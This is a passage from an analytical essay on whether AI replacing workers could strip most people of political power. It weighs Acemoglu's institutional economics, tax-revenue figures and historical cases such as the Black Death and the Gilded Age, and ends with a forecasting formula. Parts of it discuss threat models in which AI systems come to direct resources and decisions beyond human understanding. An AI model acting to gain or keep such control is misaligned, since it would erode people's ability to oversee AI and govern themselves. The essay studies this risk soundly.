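The proposal is also in tension with its own argument. If governments neglect people whose taxes they do not need, replacing workers' taxes with AI revenue could make the neglect worse. Taxing only final consumption reduces this problem, because the government would still gain when people had money to spend on AI services. But it would also exempt sales from one business to another, which probably include much of the AI that replaces office workers. The tax could still be worth having whether or not the resource curse is real, because a government that loses income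 tax must find money somewhere.

### Do the forecasts need link 1?

The settler-mortality dispute is mainly about whether institutions determine how rich a country is. None of the three arguments requires that they do. Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which the economy booms and people may live well, while AI systems direct a growing share of its resources. Drago and Laine also expect enormous output. In both accounts, new technology first moves income away from workers, and the political effects follow. The arguments would be only slightly weaker even if Albouy's criticisms were entirely right. They do depend on the part of link 1 about how income is divided, but hardly anyone disputes that part.

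A strong effect of institutions on national income would be a reason for hope. If excluding most people made a country much poorer, doing so would hurt its rulers and put the country at a disadvantage against its rivals. The forecasts assume that AI removes most of these drawbacks.

The model in Acemoglu's Nobel lecture can show how. The rich own the capital and also take a share μ of workers' pay, and workers respond by working less. Leaving taxes aside, the income of the rich is proportional to

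[α + μ(1 − α)] × (1 − μ)^((1 − α) ÷ (ϕ + α)),

where α is capital's share of total income, and a higher ϕ means that effort responds less to pay. The first part is the share the rich receive, and the second is the shrinking of the economy as they take more. Their best choice is μ = ϕ ÷ (1 + ϕ), or half of workers' pay if ϕ is 1, the value the lecture uses for its charts.

Suppose the rich take 90 percent of workers' pay rather than half. If labour earns 60 percent of all income, roughly its share in the United States for the past century, the rich lose 33 percent of their own income because workers put in less effort. If labour earns only 5 percent, they lose about 2 percent. The prospect of this loss once gave even a selfish elite a good reason for restraint, but in this model that reason almost disappears when labour's share is so small. The elite still would not gain money by taking more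 than half, so it would need another motive, such as keeping people too poor to organise.

### What Acemoglu expects from AI

Acemoglu says AI may be a critical juncture, like colonisation or industrialisation, when small differences between countries' institutions lead to very different results. He does not predict disempowerment. If companies use AI to make workers more productive, workers and owners can both gain. If companies instead pursue what he calls "excessive automation", replacing people even where people would do the job more efficiently, most workers would lose and the economy as a whole could suffer.

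Acemoglu thinks the choice to automate work depends partly on who has power and partly on what technologists believe. In earlier work with Pascual Restrepo, he attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to automation's uneven effects across groups of workers. He argues that the technology industry favoured automation partly because its leaders saw workers as fallible and dispensable, and that better rules could therefore steer AI in another direction. Kulveit and colleagues also think people can intervene, but they expect competition to punish any company or country that holds back.

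When he gave the lecture in December 2024, Acemoglu was especially worried that companies would replace people with AI that was not yet good enough. AI can now do much more skilled work, and companies increasingly have reason to use it simply because it does the job better or more cheaply. This makes wasteful replacement less likely but does not protect workers. As Irwin and colleagues recount, Acemoglu and Johnson argue that technology brings broad prosperity only if it raises the value of workers' labour and workers have the bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

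Acemoglu also gives an example of concentrated wealth that did not lead to lasting control. By the end of the nineteenth century, Standard Oil, J.P. Morgan and Carnegie Steel dominated their industries in the United States and were gaining political power, but reformers won antitrust laws, a federal income tax and more room for collective bargaining. In medieval Venice, a few rich families in a similar position had taken over politics and closed the economy to newcomers. The American case is good evidence that link 2 need not lead to link 4 in a democracy. But the companies of that time needed workers, who could strike. AI companies may not need workers, in which case similar reforms would have to depend more on votes.

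His theory also suggests when a ruling group will accept a new technology. In an invented example, a group receives 10 a year now, and would receive 12 if it allowed the technology and kept power, or 4 if it lost power. If the group values each year at 95 percent of the one before, blocking the technology is worth 200 in total. Allowing it is worth about 194 if the group has a 30 percent chance of losing power after the first year, but about 225 if the chance is 10 percent. The rulers of nineteenth-century Russia and Austria feared that railways and factories would loosen their hold on power. AI may seem less threatening to rulers because it can also help them watch for unrest.

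### Where the past could mislead

Workers in the past could often escape bad rules because someone else wanted their labour. Acemoglu and colleagues (2005) describe how early American states sold banking monopolies to raise money. This became harder as states competed for investment and migrants, and as they dropped property requirements for voting, which added pressure from voters. By about 1914 the United States had almost 28,000 banks, while Mexico, which lacked both pressures, had 42 in about 1910. People who fled Peru's mining draft also benefited because employers elsewhere wanted workers. If AI replaces labour in every industry and country, nobody will have that reason to compete for people. In this respect, history may be a poor reason to call the forecasts too pessimistic.

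History may overstate the risk of disempowerment. Most of the evidence for the vicious circle comes from colonies and dictatorships, whereas the countries leading in AI include rich democracies with courts, a free press and experience of regulating large companies. Rich democracies have rarely collapsed, but all of them have so far depended on their citizens' work and taxes, so their record doesn't show how they would cope if they no longer needed either.

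Rapid change could harm workers, but it could also ruin elites. Irwin and colleagues point to Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose quickly while real wages stagnated. Workers had time to organise and gain political rights afterwards. If AI replaces most workers within a decade, laws and unions may adapt too late. On elites, Kulveit and colleagues discuss an argument by Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to industrial entrepreneurs despite its strong initial position. This counts against the idea that today's owners will stay in control, but it gives people who own nothing no reason to expect that they will fare better.

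Force also matters. The Black Death killed about 40 percent of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made the surviving workers more valuable. In western Europe peasants used this to win their freedom, but in much of eastern Europe landlords imposed serfdom on people who had been relatively free. The 2005 paper follows the historian Robert Brenner in attributing the difference to political power, including how well villages had organised against their lords. In England, protesters later failed to stop landowners from enclosing common land, and the state defeated their revolts from 1549 to 1831.

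In these cases, people whose work was valuable did not always have power, which counts against a simple reading of the forecasts. Organisation and rights also mattered, and they might survive the loss of jobs. But eastern landlords and the English state needed men to enforce their orders. If a small group could enforce its orders with AI instead, organisation might protect people less than it did in the past, and the historical cases would understate the danger.

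### How much governments still depend on labour

By late 2026, most working-age people in rich countries still had jobs, and governments depended heavily on taxing them. Drago and Laine report that corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. Even if AI companies had paid all of those taxes, governments would have needed other sources for almost nine-tenths of their income. Irwin and colleagues cite early signs that young people are struggling to find work in occupations exposed to AI, but experienced workers have mostly kept their jobs.

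Irwin and colleagues also give a formula for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) ÷ [1 + ε(1 − α)],

where α is again capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly taxable work responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, the maximum is about 46 percent of GDP when labour earns 60 percent of income, but under 10 percent when labour earns 10 percent. A government could therefore lose most of its potential revenue from workers while many of them still had jobs.

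Drago and Laine suggest watching for the point at which government finances resemble those of resource-rich countries. Their own figures show why this is not enough. Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, yet Norway is one of the best-governed countries in the world and the Congo is one of the poorest.

### What the uncertainty does to a forecast

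A forecaster does not have to decide whether the historical model is true. Let w be the probability that it holds for AI, so that losing economic power costs people political power, those who gain power change the rules, and the new arrangement lasts. Then

forecast = w × p(if the model holds) + (1 − w) × p(if it does not),

where p is the probability that most people lose their influence. The inputs below are invented to show how the formula works.

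| w | Forecaster A: 60% if the model holds, 10% if not | Forecaster B: 60% if the model holds, 50% if not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 58% |

Forecaster A's answer rises by 5 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in w, while Forecaster B's rises by only 1 point, because B expects disempowerment to be likely even without a vicious circle. B might think, for example, that military competition will force governments to hand decisions to AI systems that people cannot follow. Someone who doubts that AI will ever replace most workers might put the probability of disempowerment at 4 percent with a vicious circle and 2 percent without one, so w would hardly affect that forecast either.

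Forecaster A should change w more in response to evidence on what happens when governments stop needing their citizens than in response to another study of settler deaths. If new mortality data lowered w from 0.50 to 0.48, A's forecast would fall from 35 to 34 percent. If a rich democracy stayed accountable after most of its people stopped working, and this lowered w from 0.50 to 0.20, the forecast would fall to 20 percent.
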